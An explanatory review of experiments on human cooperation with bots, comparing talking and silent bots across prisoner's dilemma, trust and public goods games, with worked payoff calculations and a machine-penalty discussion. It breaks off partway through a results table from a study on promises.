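# Do Bots That Can Talk Get More Cooperation from People than Bots That Cannot?

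## What is being compared, and how is cooperation with a bot measured?

Experiments on human–machine cooperation pair a person with a computer program, or bot, in a game where each can help or exploit the other. Both do better by working together than by fighting, but each can gain by leaving the helping to the other. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) traces this research back to the 1980s, when Robert Axelrod organised a tournament to find the best program for such a game. The winner, tit-for-tat, cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's previous move.

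A simple bot, such as tit-for-tat, chooses moves by a rule or a learning algorithm and sends no messages. A conversational bot sends messages and responds to its partner's, either from a fixed menu of phrases or in free text. Many recent conversational bots are language models, which are trained on text and can converse about almost anything.

Talking bots and silent bots usually differ in more than talk, so comparing how much people cooperate with each doesn't isolate the effect of talking. A language model also chooses its moves differently from a ten-line program, perhaps more generously, and it may strike people as more human. If people treat it better, the cause could be its words, its moves or the impression it makes. Two studies found more cooperation when person and bot could exchange messages. In *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018), the bot was a learning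 algorithm with a menu of phrases, and in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people chatted freely with a language model. How far such findings answer the question depends on what the experimenters compared and how they measured cooperation.

### The prisoner's dilemma and three ways to keep score

Most of the experiments use the prisoner's dilemma. Each player chooses, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Anwar and Georgalos use the following payoffs, with the human's points first:

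| | Bot cooperates | Bot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Human cooperates** | 30 and 30 (total 60) | 0 and 37 (total 37) |
| **Human defects** | 37 and 0 (total 37) | 17 and 17 (total 34) |

Game theorists label the four numbers T = 37 (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R = 30 (the reward for cooperating together), P = 17 (the punishment when both defect) and S = 0 (the "sucker's" payoff). If the bot cooperates, the human gets 30 by cooperating and 37 by defecting. If the bot defects, the human gets 0 by cooperating and 17 by defecting. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 17 each instead of the 30 each they would get by cooperating.

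A human who defects on a cooperating bot gains 7 points, or 56 pence at the rate Anwar and Georgalos paid, while the bot loses 30. Cooperating with a defecting bot lowers the human's score by 17 points and raises the combined total by only 3.

Social welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs, so a round of this game is worth 60, 37 or 34 points. The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which one named player, usually the human, cooperates. Mutual cooperation is the share of rounds in which both players cooperate. If the human cooperates in eight rounds out of ten and the bot in five, both cooperate in three to five rounds. A bot that defects often lowers mutual cooperation, however often its partner cooperates. The human's cooperation rate is therefore a more direct measure of how much cooperation bots get from people than mutual cooperation, which also depends on the bot's choices.

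In some games, no move is labeled "cooperate". For instance, two players may do best by taking turns at the better prize. To have one definition for many games, Crandall and colleagues count a round as mutual cooperation when the players reach the Nash bargaining solution. This is the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains over their maximin values. A player's maximin value is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the table above, that value is 17, which a player can guarantee by defecting. The product is 13 × 13 = 169 when both cooperate, zero when both defect, and negative (20 × −17) when one exploits the other, so the definition matches what everybody already calls cooperation. Crandall and colleagues judge a player's success by its payoffs and treat mutual cooperation only as a supporting factor.

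### The trust game

A person may defect in the prisoner's dilemma out of greed, or out of fear that the other player will defect. The trust game separates these motives because the players move in turn. One player may send money to the other, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) triple the transfer in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, so if the sender gives up 10 points, the receiver gets 30. Both players end up better off than at the start if the receiver returns 15, but the sender loses 10 if the receiver returns nothing.

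Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, reduced the game to one choice per player. The first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or carry on. If the first player carries on, the second chooses between 70 points each and 100 for itself with nothing for the first player. A person in the first role has to guess what the bot will do, so carrying on is a sign of trust. A person in the second role knows that the bot has already taken the risk, so taking the 100 points exploits a cooperative partner and can't be explained by fear of being exploited.

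### Repetition and messages

Karpus and colleagues had each participant play a one-shot game, meaning a single game played once, so no choice could have consequences in later rounds. Anwar and Georgalos had each participant play seven supergames, each a series of repeated rounds with the same partner. After every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, which makes five rounds on average. Participants played each supergame against a fresh copy of the language model with no memory of earlier supergames. When rounds repeat, a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds, so even a selfish player may do best by cooperating if a further round is likely enough.

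In the first round of a supergame, neither side has seen the other move, so the human's choice reflects expectations, past experience and whatever the two have said to each other. From the second round on, the choice is partly a response to how the bot has played. A cooperation rate over all rounds combines both kinds of choice, which is why Anwar and Georgalos also report the first round separately.

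The messages in these experiments are nearly always cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send and not binding. A player can propose that both cooperate and then defect without penalty. The format of the messages varies. Crandall and colleagues let each player choose from a fixed set of phrases at the start of every round, and a player saw the partner's message only after sending its own. Anwar and Georgalos let people type whatever they liked. In one condition, people could type for two minutes before every round. In another, they could type for three minutes before the first round and not again, which is called pre-play communication.

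### Four comparisons

The cleanest comparison uses the same bot with and without messages. Crandall and colleagues built their talking algorithm, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), on top of an older one called S++, and the two are identical when no messages are possible. Anwar and Georgalos kept OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the partner and varied the chat. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (2024) describes a similar comparison in a treasure-hunting game, between a communicating bot and a mute one that share a planning module. It measures cooperation by how few turns the pair needs, since no single move in the game counts as cooperating.

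Only this comparison isolates the effect of talk, but that effect includes what the human says as well as what the bot says. Someone who has just typed a promise may feel bound by it regardless of what the bot wrote. Allowing messages can also change the bot's moves as well as the human's, because S# favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal, and GPT-5.2 chose its moves with the conversation as part of its input. To separate these effects, an experimenter needs further versions of the bot, such as the early form of S# that sent messages but ignored the replies.

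Other experimenters compare a simple bot with a language model. This can show which of the two gets more cooperation, which is useful to anyone deploying one of them, but it reveals little about why. The language model may do better because it talks, because it forgives more readily, or because people have heard of ChatGPT and have expectations about it. One remedy is to also test the language model without letting it talk. Another is to vary only the label. *When Trust Collides* (2025) told participants that they faced a human, a rule-based program or a language model, for 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma each, but a language model played all three parts. Since the same system chose the moves in every condition, any difference between conditions comes from what participants believed about their partner.

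The machine penalty is the amount by which people cooperate less with a machine than with a human in the same game. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) applies the term to partners *identified* as artificial. People may cooperate just as much with a bot they take for a human. A fair estimate also requires the human and the bot to behave alike. Karpus and colleagues first recorded how often people cooperated with other people, then had the AI cooperate with the same probability in the same role. This works for a single move, but over many rounds each player's moves depend on the other's, so matching an average is no longer enough. The experiment in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) avoids this problem by using fixed strategies (always cooperate, tit-for-tat, never cooperate) and presenting each one under both a human label and an AI label.

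Comparing bot partners with human partners does not by itself show the effect of talk. To test whether messages raise cooperation more with a bot than with a person, a study needs four groups: bot partners and human partners, each with and without messages. Anwar and Georgalos left out human pairs without chat, reasoning that earlier research had settled how chat affects cooperation between people. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell whether chat affects cooperation differently with bots than with people.

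Finally, some experimenters compare a disclosed bot with a hidden one, where disclosure means truthfully telling people that their partner is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), studied how much cooperation a bot loses when people are told what it is. If the bot's program is held fixed, this comparison isolates the effect of knowing that the partner is a machine. It doesn't measure the effect of the bot's words unless the experimenter varies those too.

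"Hidden" can mean that the experimenter claims the bot is a person, says nothing, or says that the partner could be a person or a bot. Crandall and colleagues used an interface that concealed who the partner was. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) included a condition in which participants knew that ChatGPT might have made their partner's decision, but not whether it had. These arrangements are not equivalent, because someone who vaguely suspects that a bot is involved is in a different position from someone who feels sure the partner is human.

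Hiding the bot also makes it harder to interpret comparisons between play with and without messages. If people don't know what they are playing with, a fluent message may raise cooperation only because they think a person wrote it, and that gain could disappear once they are told about the bot. Anwar and Georgalos told their participants that the partner was an AI chatbot, so their comparison of chat with no chat avoids this problem.

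### Does the bot's payoff count?

A human partner keeps the money, but a bot has no use for it. Makovi and colleagues concede this, though they add that people think bots act as if they wanted the money. The difference changes what cooperation means. In the table above, a person who cooperates with a cooperating bot gives up 7 points so that the bot can have 30. This is generous and efficient if another person receives the 30 points, but if nobody does, the person has paid 56 pence only to raise the bot's score.

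Von Schenk and colleagues checked the instructions of 160 experiments to see who received the bot's earnings. In two studies the money went to the programmer who had written the algorithm, and in seven it went to a person who had no part in the task. In fourteen, participants were told that the machine itself earned the money, and in five that nobody did. In the remaining 132, participants were told nothing about this and had to guess. A low cooperation rate in those studies may reflect a belief that failing to cooperate would leave no one poorer, as much as any dislike of machines.

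Whether cooperation looks better than defection can depend on whether we measure the human's payoff or the pair's joint payoff. Suppose a supergame lasts five rounds and the bot always cooperates. A human who always cooperates earns 150 points, and the pair earns 300. A human who always defects earns 185, which is also the pair's total because the bot gets nothing. Defection therefore gives the human more points but lowers the joint payoff. If the bot plays tit-for-tat instead, a human who always defects earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, for a total of 105, and the pair earns 173. A human who always cooperates still earns 150 and the pair 300, so cooperation is better by both measures. A bot that always cooperates can thus raise people's earnings by letting them exploit it, while a bot that responds to defection by defecting gives people a selfish reason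 to cooperate, even if the bot's own points are worthless.

Neither measure is right for every case. Von Schenk and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, a company or a person usually receives what a machine earns. The joint payoff is then a sum of human gains. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, ChatGPT decided on behalf of a real participant, who received the resulting payoff. Anwar and Georgalos say they paid participants for their own points and mention no recipient for the AI's points. In their experiment, a round of mutual cooperation adds 60 points to the pair's joint score, but only 30 of those points are paid to a person.

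## How far do people trust bots that say nothing?

People will take a risk on a silent bot about as readily as on a human stranger, at least when they stand to gain from it. They are much less willing to share with a bot than with a person, or to return its favours. A talking bot would have to narrow that gap to get more cooperation than a silent one.

### Bots in a society of four roles

Makovi and colleagues studied trust in a miniature society of beneficiaries, helpers, punishers and trustors. Their five studies involved 7,917 people, all recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A bot could take any role except trustor. The screen labeled each player "MTurk worker" or "Bot", with a picture of a person or a robot.

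The game has two stages. In the first, the helper and the punisher start with money and the beneficiary starts with none. The helper either splits its money evenly with the beneficiary or keeps all of it. The punisher sees this choice and, if the helper kept everything, may give up a quarter of its own money to make the helper lose half.

The second stage is the trust game described earlier, except that the trustor learns what the helper (or, in some conditions, the punisher) did before deciding how much money to send that player. Everyone knows from the start that a trustor will be watching, so a helper may share out of kindness or to look trustworthy.

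Each trustor decided in advance how much money to send to a helper who shared and how much to send to one who didn't. Makovi and colleagues call the difference the trust-gain. In the all-human game, trustors sent 68 per cent of their money to helpers who shared and 14 per cent to those who didn't, a trust-gain of 54 percentage points.

Study 2, with 3,761 people, supplies the main comparisons:

| | With a bot | All human |
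|---|---|---|
| **Bot as beneficiary** | | |
| People who shared with it | 59% | 86% |
| Punishers who punished a person for not sharing with it | 27% | 48% |
| Trust-gain for a person who shared with it | 36 points | 54 points |
| Trust-gain for punishing a person who didn't share with it | 5 points | 21 points |
| **Bot as helper** | | |
| Trust-gain for sharing with a person | 45 points | 54 points |
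| Punishers who punished it for not sharing | 42% | 48% |
| **Bot as punisher** | | |
| Trust-gain for punishing a person who didn't share | 19 points | 21 points |

A bot that helped a person earned somewhat less trust than a human helper, and a bot that punished selfishness earned about as much as a human punisher, but both differences are small enough to be chance. The differences were larger when the bot was the recipient. People gave less to bots than to humans, and others judged them less harshly for refusing a bot. Other people entrusted 27 per cent of their money to someone who had refused to share with a bot, nearly twice what they entrusted to someone who had refused a human. Those who did share received similar amounts in both cases (63 and 68 per cent).

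Makovi and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for why people share less with bots. Punishing someone for stinginess towards a bot earns the punisher almost no trust, so few people do it. With little risk of punishment, people then share less. Participants' written reasons are consistent with this explanation. When the beneficiary was human, 47 per cent cited a moral or other general principle, compared with 21 per cent when it was a bot.

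Whenever a bot's decision affected someone's payment, the program made that decision at random, so a bot that had shared was no more likely than any other to return a trustor's money. The 45 points therefore measure only what people infer from the good behaviour of something called "Bot", before they have any experience of whether it returns their money.

### Do people agree on how to treat a bot?

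People might hesitate to trust bots because they don't know what others think is right. In Study 3, Makovi and colleagues asked 2,514 people in the trustor's position whether helpers should share (or punishers punish), and how many other participants would say the same. Those who guessed that more people agreed with them also reported a larger trust-gain for players who shared or punished. For sharing, a guess ten points higher went with a trust-gain about 2.6 points larger, after the researchers adjusted for each person's own opinion and for how many helpers the person thought actually shared. The link was weaker for punishing. Participants tended to underestimate how many others agreed with them.

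This is only a correlation, and the full model explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in trust-gains. Two further studies tested whether telling people about the agreement changed their behaviour.

For Study 4, the researchers invited trustors from Study 2 back about a year later and told them that 93 per cent of participants in a similar study thought helpers should share. The trust gain for bots that shared rose from 44 points to 55. People who shared with bots gained no reliable benefit, perhaps because only 52 per cent of the trustors in that condition believed the message. The figure was true only of the all-human game, so they had some reason to doubt it. The study also had no control group, so the year's gap could account for some of the change.

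Study 5 recruited 2,077 people and avoided the deception. It randomly assigned trustors to read either that a majority favoured sharing or no message. The message benefited people who helped bots, with a trust-gain of 46 points against 37 without it, but the result for bots that helped people was unclear. The two studies thus found effects for different groups. When Makovi and colleagues pooled them, the benefit for people who helped bots remained, but the estimate for bots that helped people was compatible with no effect.

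Even the firmer result needs some caution. The researchers excluded trustors who disbelieved the message, but they could not exclude similar sceptics from the group that saw no message. When the disbelievers were included, the effect in Study 5 was no longer statistically significant. Stating a shared norm may well make people treat bots more like humans, but the evidence is thin.

### The price of disclosure

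People in these studies met a bot only once, so they couldn't learn how it behaved. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had 698 participants play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. Of these, 350 played with another person and 348 with S++, the silent learning algorithm that Crandall and colleagues later extended with messages. S++ rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

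The experimenters told some participants the truth about their partner and misled the others:

| | Believed partner was human | Believed partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner was human** | 170 people | 180 people |
| **Partner was S++** | 160 people | 188 people |

Comparing the rows shows how well S++ plays, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the label. In the row comparison, people cooperated slightly more with S++ (46 per cent of decisions) than with a human (41 per cent). Cooperation between humans fell over the 50 rounds, while cooperation with S++ stayed roughly level.

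People who thought they were playing a machine cooperated less, by about ten percentage points, whether or not they were right. The bot got more cooperation than a real human did when it passed as human, but less when it was disclosed as a bot. The disclosed bot matched the human pairs only towards the end, because their cooperation had fallen. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call this a trade-off between transparency and efficiency, since an operator who discloses the bot loses the advantage of its better strategy.

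In the first round, the label made no statistically significant difference. A statistically significant penalty appeared in the second and third rounds, even after the researchers accounted for the partner's earlier behavior. People seem to have given a supposed bot nearly the same initial chance as a supposed human, but then responded less generously to the same behavior.

The gap lasted through all 50 rounds, even though people who cooperated more with S++ also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58). "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice," Talal Rahwan, a senior member of the team, told Scientific American in *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*. The researchers also tried to close the gap by advising another 190 people before the game that players do better if they treat the bot as though it were human. These people behaved much like those who had received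 no advice.

Prejudice may not fully explain the gap in the later rounds, because S++ adapts to its partner. It begins by aiming for the payoff of mutual cooperation, but lowers that target when its partner defects and is then less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Its target fell further when people knew it was a bot. A person who held back in round two could therefore face a less cooperative partner in round thirty, and so have more reason to hold back again. The persistent gap shows that cooperation between people and S++ did not recover by itself, but not that people would ignore a bot that cooperated steadily for 50 rounds.

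### Expecting kindness and exploiting it

People may defect against a machine because they fear it will defect, or out of greed. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments to distinguish these motives. Participants played each game once, without messages, and the researchers asked them to predict their partner's choice. The AI cooperated as often as human players did.

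Four of the experiments used well-known games. In the two-step trust game described earlier, the second player chooses between 70 points for each player and 100 for itself alone. Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that both players do worst when both defect. In the stag hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too, which earns 100 points. Defecting would earn 50 and leave the other player with nothing.

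| | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust game, first player** | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| **Trust game, second player** | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| **Chicken** | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| **Stag hunt** | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. In the trust game, the first player has to trust the second, and people in that role relied on the AI as much as on a human. Second players already knew that their partner had taken the risk, and three-quarters of them repaid a human, but only a third repaid the AI.

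The evidence for the gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken is weaker. Both gaps are significant at the usual threshold only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The trust-game result is large enough that it would easily be significant under a two-sided test too.

The stag hunt helps rule out another explanation, that people simply want to beat machines. A player could finish ahead of the AI by defecting, but only by giving up points. Few people did so, although they did defect on the AI when it gained them points.

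Karpus and colleagues then tested this with a game of reciprocity in which the partner was clearly kind. The human opens with a move that makes sense only if the partner will be kind. The partner then takes a risk, even though stopping would guarantee it at least as much as it could get by continuing. Finally, the human either splits four stars equally with the partner or keeps them all. Each star is worth 50 cents. The stars were split by 43 per cent of people playing with a human but only 22 per cent of those playing with the AI. People who kept all the stars felt less guilty when their partner was the AI.

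These results also help explain the first round in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, where early cooperation could bring gains in later rounds, unlike in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. On this interpretation, people are willing to cooperate with a bot for later benefit but unwilling to make sacrifices for it. However, participants in the repeated game were not asked what they expected.

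It is less clear why people don't make the same sacrifice for machines. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people cooperate with one another partly because each side gives something up. In their view, a person who cooperates has resisted a temptation, but people see a machine as only doing what its makers built it to do, so there is no sacrifice to repay. The experiments do not test this explanation.

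### How general is the machine penalty?

*We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2022) reviews 138 experiments on how people deal with automated agents. It concludes that people generally behave more rationally and respond less emotionally and socially with these agents than with humans, though the agent's design may alter this. An earlier version (Chugunova and Sele, 2020) describes an experiment in which people shared less with automated partners in three games and felt less guilty about exploiting them. In another, people who could earn money by misreporting a coin toss lied more often when they reported to a computer.

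People's muted response to bots also has advantages. In one experiment in the review, people found coercion by a computer less unjust than coercion by a human, and retaliated less. A bot may get less credit for a kind move but also provoke less anger with a harsh one. The experiments range from auctions to medical decisions, so the review supports a general tendency but can't be used to estimate the machine penalty in any particular game.

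Most of these games had Western players, and the tendency largely disappeared when Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. Among second players in the trust game, 56 per cent repaid the AI and 66 per cent repaid a human, a difference that could be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two cooperation rates were almost identical, at 41 and 42 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 among Americans. People in Japan may still cooperate slightly less with AI than with humans, but the gap would be much smaller than the American one in the trust game.

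Who gets the bot's money also matters. In an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk and colleagues found that participants were considerably more generous to a machine, and more likely to return its favours, when they knew that a human would receive its earnings. A vaguer beneficiary seems to have less effect. In some of their replications, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues told participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the trust game.

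Incentives can also narrow the gap. In a later study, *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) put 1,988 people into groups of four for a 20-round public goods game. Every round, each player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. Each token returned only 0.4 tokens to the person who gave it, but if everyone gave everything, each player finished the round with 32 tokens instead of 20.

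All the players were human. In some groups, however, the experimenters told every member that the other three were machines. Whatever difference appeared between the two kinds of group could not come from a badly designed bot. The table gives the penalty in tokens per round, as the range of values compatible with the data at the 95 per cent level:

| What players could see or do after each round | Machine penalty |
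|---|---|
| See the total in the pot | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also reward other players | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also punish other players | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also reward or punish other players | −1.5 to 2.3 |

A reward cost the giver 4 tokens and gave the recipient 12, while a punishment cost the punisher 4 and took 12 from the recipient. Either option alone raised contributions in both kinds of group but did not eliminate the penalty. The penalty was no longer detectable only when players had both options.

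Makovi and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. When only rewards were possible, people who thought they were playing with machines cut their contributions after receiving two or three rewards, as if to find out how little they could give and still be rewarded. They did not do this when punishment was also possible, even though players used it in at most 4 per cent of cases. The researchers had not predicted this pattern and describe the analysis as exploratory.

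The penalty may also have persisted after it ceased to be detectable, since the last range still allows for a penalty of up to 2.3 tokens. All four members of a "machine" group believed the same thing, so each had reason to hold back, and each then saw the others contributing little. The measured gap therefore includes people's responses to those low contributions as well as their initial reluctance.

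The penalty does not appear in every group. When the experimenters described only one or two of the other players as machines, people contributed as much as in groups they believed to be wholly human. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* reports that the group's behaviour, not the label on a partner, predicted cooperation when people saw only anonymous group results. A machine among several people may reduce cooperation only slightly, but a machine has more difficulty getting cooperation when it is a person's only partner, as it usually is in experiments on talking bots.

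### What silence leaves untested

None of these bots could tell its partners what it would do. S++ would tolerate an occasional lapse but punish repeated ones, and its partners had to work this out from its moves and their results. A sentence before the first round might have helped them understand this sooner, or it might have had no effect, since the researchers' own advice achieved little.

The trust games give a more specific reason to doubt that a bot would get more cooperation by promising to cooperate. Most of the Americans in those games already expected the bot to cooperate and took advantage of it. A promise could help if people defected because they expected the bot to defect, but these people would learn nothing new from it and might even conclude that they could safely exploit the bot. To change their behaviour, the bot would have to send a different message, such as one that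 warns them that defection will have consequences or makes them feel that they owe the bot something. A warning has little force in a game that ends after one move, so talk can have more effect in repeated games.

The people in these games couldn't make promises either. Someone who has told a partner "I'll cooperate" may want to keep their word, though Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people broke promises to a computer more readily than promises to a human. Makovi and colleagues tested whether an experimenter's statement about shared norms would raise trust, but not whether a bot could raise it by appealing to those norms itself.

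Anwar and Georgalos observe that the machine penalty is clearest in one-shot games without communication. They don't assume that conversation is the remedy, because in earlier research a reply that made people feel heard lost part of its effect once they knew an AI had written it.

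## Why would messages that bind no one change what people do?

Non-binding messages, or "cheap talk," don't change a game's payoffs, so standard game theory predicts that selfish players who meet only once will ignore them. When the game repeats, messages can matter because a player's best strategy depends on what they expect their partner to do, and a message can change that expectation. Messages can also sway people who aren't purely selfish, since defecting may feel worse when it breaks a promise.

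### Cooperation as a bet on the partner

With an 80 per cent chance of another round, a supergame lasts five rounds on average. Suppose the partner follows grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the supergame. Under the payoffs introduced earlier (T = 37, R = 30, P = 17, S = 0), a player can expect 150 points from always cooperating and 105 from always defecting, the same totals as against tit-for-tat.

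Cooperation would not pay if the game were likely to end soon. With a continuation probability of δ, a supergame lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and a player who faces grim trigger does at least as well by cooperating when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

This simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 7/20 = 0.35. At 0.35, a defector gains 7 points immediately, then loses 13 points a round for an average of 0.54 more rounds, which is also 7 points in total. An 80 per cent chance of another round is well above this threshold, so two players who both follow grim trigger have no selfish reason to stop cooperating.

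Two players who always defect have no selfish reason to stop either, because a lone cooperator only gives up 17 points. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing plans alone. As Anwar and Georgalos explain, which one the players end up in depends on what each expects of the other. The table gives a player's expected total for each pair of plans:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
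|---|---|---|
| **Player plays grim trigger** | 150 | 68 |
| **Player always defects** | 105 | 85 |

The 68 comes from getting nothing in the first round and 17 in each of the other four. Choosing grim trigger over constant defection gains 45 points against a partner who also plays grim trigger and loses 17 against one who always defects. If p is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 45p ≥ 17(1 − p), or p ≥ 17/62, which is about 27 per cent. A selfish player should therefore defect if they put the chance at 20 per cent but cooperate if they put it at 35 per cent. A message that moves the player from one estimate to the other changes which plan is best, even though the payoffs stay the same.

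The calculation leaves out a third kind of partner, one who cooperates no matter what. Against such a partner, constant defection earns 185 points and cooperation only 150. Suppose a player is sure that the partner is friendly but doesn't know whether it would retaliate. Compared with constant defection, cooperating earns 45 more points if the partner would retaliate and 35 fewer if it wouldn't, so the player should cooperate only if retaliation is at least 44 per cent likely. "I will cooperate" therefore gives the player less reason to cooperate than "I will cooperate as long as you do". The difference could matter a lot with bots, which many people already expect to be kind.

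### Why believe the message, and what else can it do?

Players have a reason to say they will cooperate whether or not they intend to. Someone who plans to defect throughout earns 105 points if the partner starts out cooperating and 85 if not, so a successful lie gains them 20 points. The partner therefore can't tell from a friendly message alone whether the sender intends to cooperate.

A message that binds no one may still be believable. If the partner believes it and responds with grim trigger, the sender earns more by keeping to it (150) than by breaking it (105). Many people also dislike lying. *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation* predicts that communication will help players coordinate on cooperation, but it assumes that many of them dislike lying. Anwar and Georgalos write that for a machine partner, what the AI says must give people some information about what it will do,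 and people must believe it.

By talking, one player can also suggest an arrangement that the other hadn't thought of. There isn't much to discover in this prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation plainly beats both mutual defection and taking turns exploiting each other. Other games leave more to discover. In *Communication increases cooperation among students* (2025), stag hunt players coordinated on the better outcome more often as the trials went on, but only when they could communicate.

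Even in the prisoner's dilemma, it isn't obvious what the players should do after one of them defects. Under grim trigger, a single defection leaves both with 17 points a round from then on, so if they can talk, both will want to start afresh. But a player who expects a fresh start can defect, apologise and go back to cooperating, for an expected 37 + 0.8 × 150 = 157 points. That is more than the 150 from cooperating throughout, so being able to talk can weaken the threat that kept the players cooperating.

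A better agreement punishes the offender. The online appendix (Dvorak and Fehrler 2023) to *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler 2024), a study of chat in repeated games, describes such a plan. After a defection, the offender cooperates for one round while the other player defects, and then both return to cooperation. With the payoffs used here, the offender expects 120 points from accepting this punishment and 113 from delaying it by a round. The wronged player expects 157, so has no reason to skip it. Defecting in the first place yields 133, less than the 150 from cooperating. The plan works in theory, but two players would have trouble arriving at it without talking.

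It is unclear whether easy forgiveness undermines cooperation. In the working-paper version of their study, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) review several experiments that let players talk during play. Two found no loss of cooperation where the theory predicted one. In another, players cooperated slightly less when they could talk again midway than when they could talk only at the start.

### What chat adds when people play people

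Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment had 458 participants at the University of Konstanz. They played seven supergames with the payoffs above and the same 80 per cent chance of another round. Anwar and Georgalos later used this design for their language-model experiment. Some participants couldn't communicate. Others chatted freely for two minutes before the first round, and a third group could do that and also chat for 40 seconds before every later round.

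One time in ten, the computer scored a player as if the partner had made the opposite move. These errors shrink the difference between good and bad outcomes, which makes cooperation harder to sustain. The continuation probability it requires rises from 0.35 to 0.5, and the belief at which cooperation becomes worthwhile rises from 27 to 40 per cent.

In the simplest condition, players saw their partner's true choice as well as the possibly mistaken signal. Chat before the first round raised cooperation in this condition by 53 percentage points over all supergames, and by 66 points in the last three. Most of the increase was already present in the first round. In the last three supergames, people cooperated in that round about 38 per cent of the time without chat and 98 per cent of the time with it. Players without chat had some reason for pessimism, because so few people cooperated at the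 start that a player who judged the others correctly had little or nothing to gain by cooperating.

That is close to what the theory predicts if talk works by changing beliefs. But changed beliefs may not be the only cause, since people also made promises in these chats and may have felt bound by them. Research assistants who classified the messages found that players used them mainly to coordinate and to share information.

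In other conditions, players saw only a signal of their partner's choice, never the choice itself, so a partner who seemed to defect might have chosen to cooperate. Chat before the first round still raised cooperation by 39 or 44 points, depending on who saw which signals, but the effect wore off, and cooperation fell by 31 and 35 points over eleven rounds. When players could chat before every round, it fell by 8 points in one condition and by less than 1 in the other. Continued chat also helped pairs recover. After a round in which both seemed to have defected, players with only an opening chat went back to cooperating 14 or 7 per cent of the time, compared with 34 or 37 per cent for players who could keep talking. These estimates are rough, but they fit the idea that later messages help by clearing up misunderstandings and restoring cooperation after it breaks down, and so matter less when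 players can see exactly what happened.

### A game played only once

A selfish player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting, whatever the partner does. Defecting earns 7 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates and 17 more if the partner defects. If the partner will cooperate with probability q, the expected gain from defecting is 17 − 10q, which is still 7 when q is 1. A convincing message can therefore reduce the gain from defecting but can't eliminate it. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025) reports a similar result for whole populations. In its evolutionary model, players can signal an intention to cooperate before they play, but this alone can't sustain cooperation among anonymous strangers who mix freely.

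A player's beliefs about what her partner will do can matter again if she cares about the partner's earnings. Suppose she values each of the partner's points at half of one of her own. If the partner cooperates, she gives up 7 points by cooperating and the partner gains 30, which are worth 15 to her, so she comes out 8 ahead. If the partner defects, she gives up 17 by cooperating and the partner gains 20, which leaves her 7 behind. She should cooperate if she thinks the partner is at least 47 per cent likely to do so, and a message might raise her estimate above that level. A message would not change the choice of someone who places no value on the partner's points, which may be how many people feel about a bot whose earnings go to nobody.

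Messages can also influence people through guilt. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested this with a one-shot trust game. Player A can stay out, which gives both players $5, or come in. If A comes in, B can keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gives B $10 and gives A $12, unless the die shows a one, which leaves A with nothing. If A comes in and gets nothing, A can't tell whether B kept the $14 or rolled a one. B had to choose before learning whether A had come in.

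In some sessions, one of the players could first write the other a note. In two of the five groups, the experimenters also raised the payment for staying out to $7, which made trusting B less attractive:

| Payment if A stays out | Who could write | A came in | B chose to roll | Both did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$5** | Nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| **$5** | B | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| **$5** | A | 67% | 39% | 26% |
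| **$7** | Nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% |
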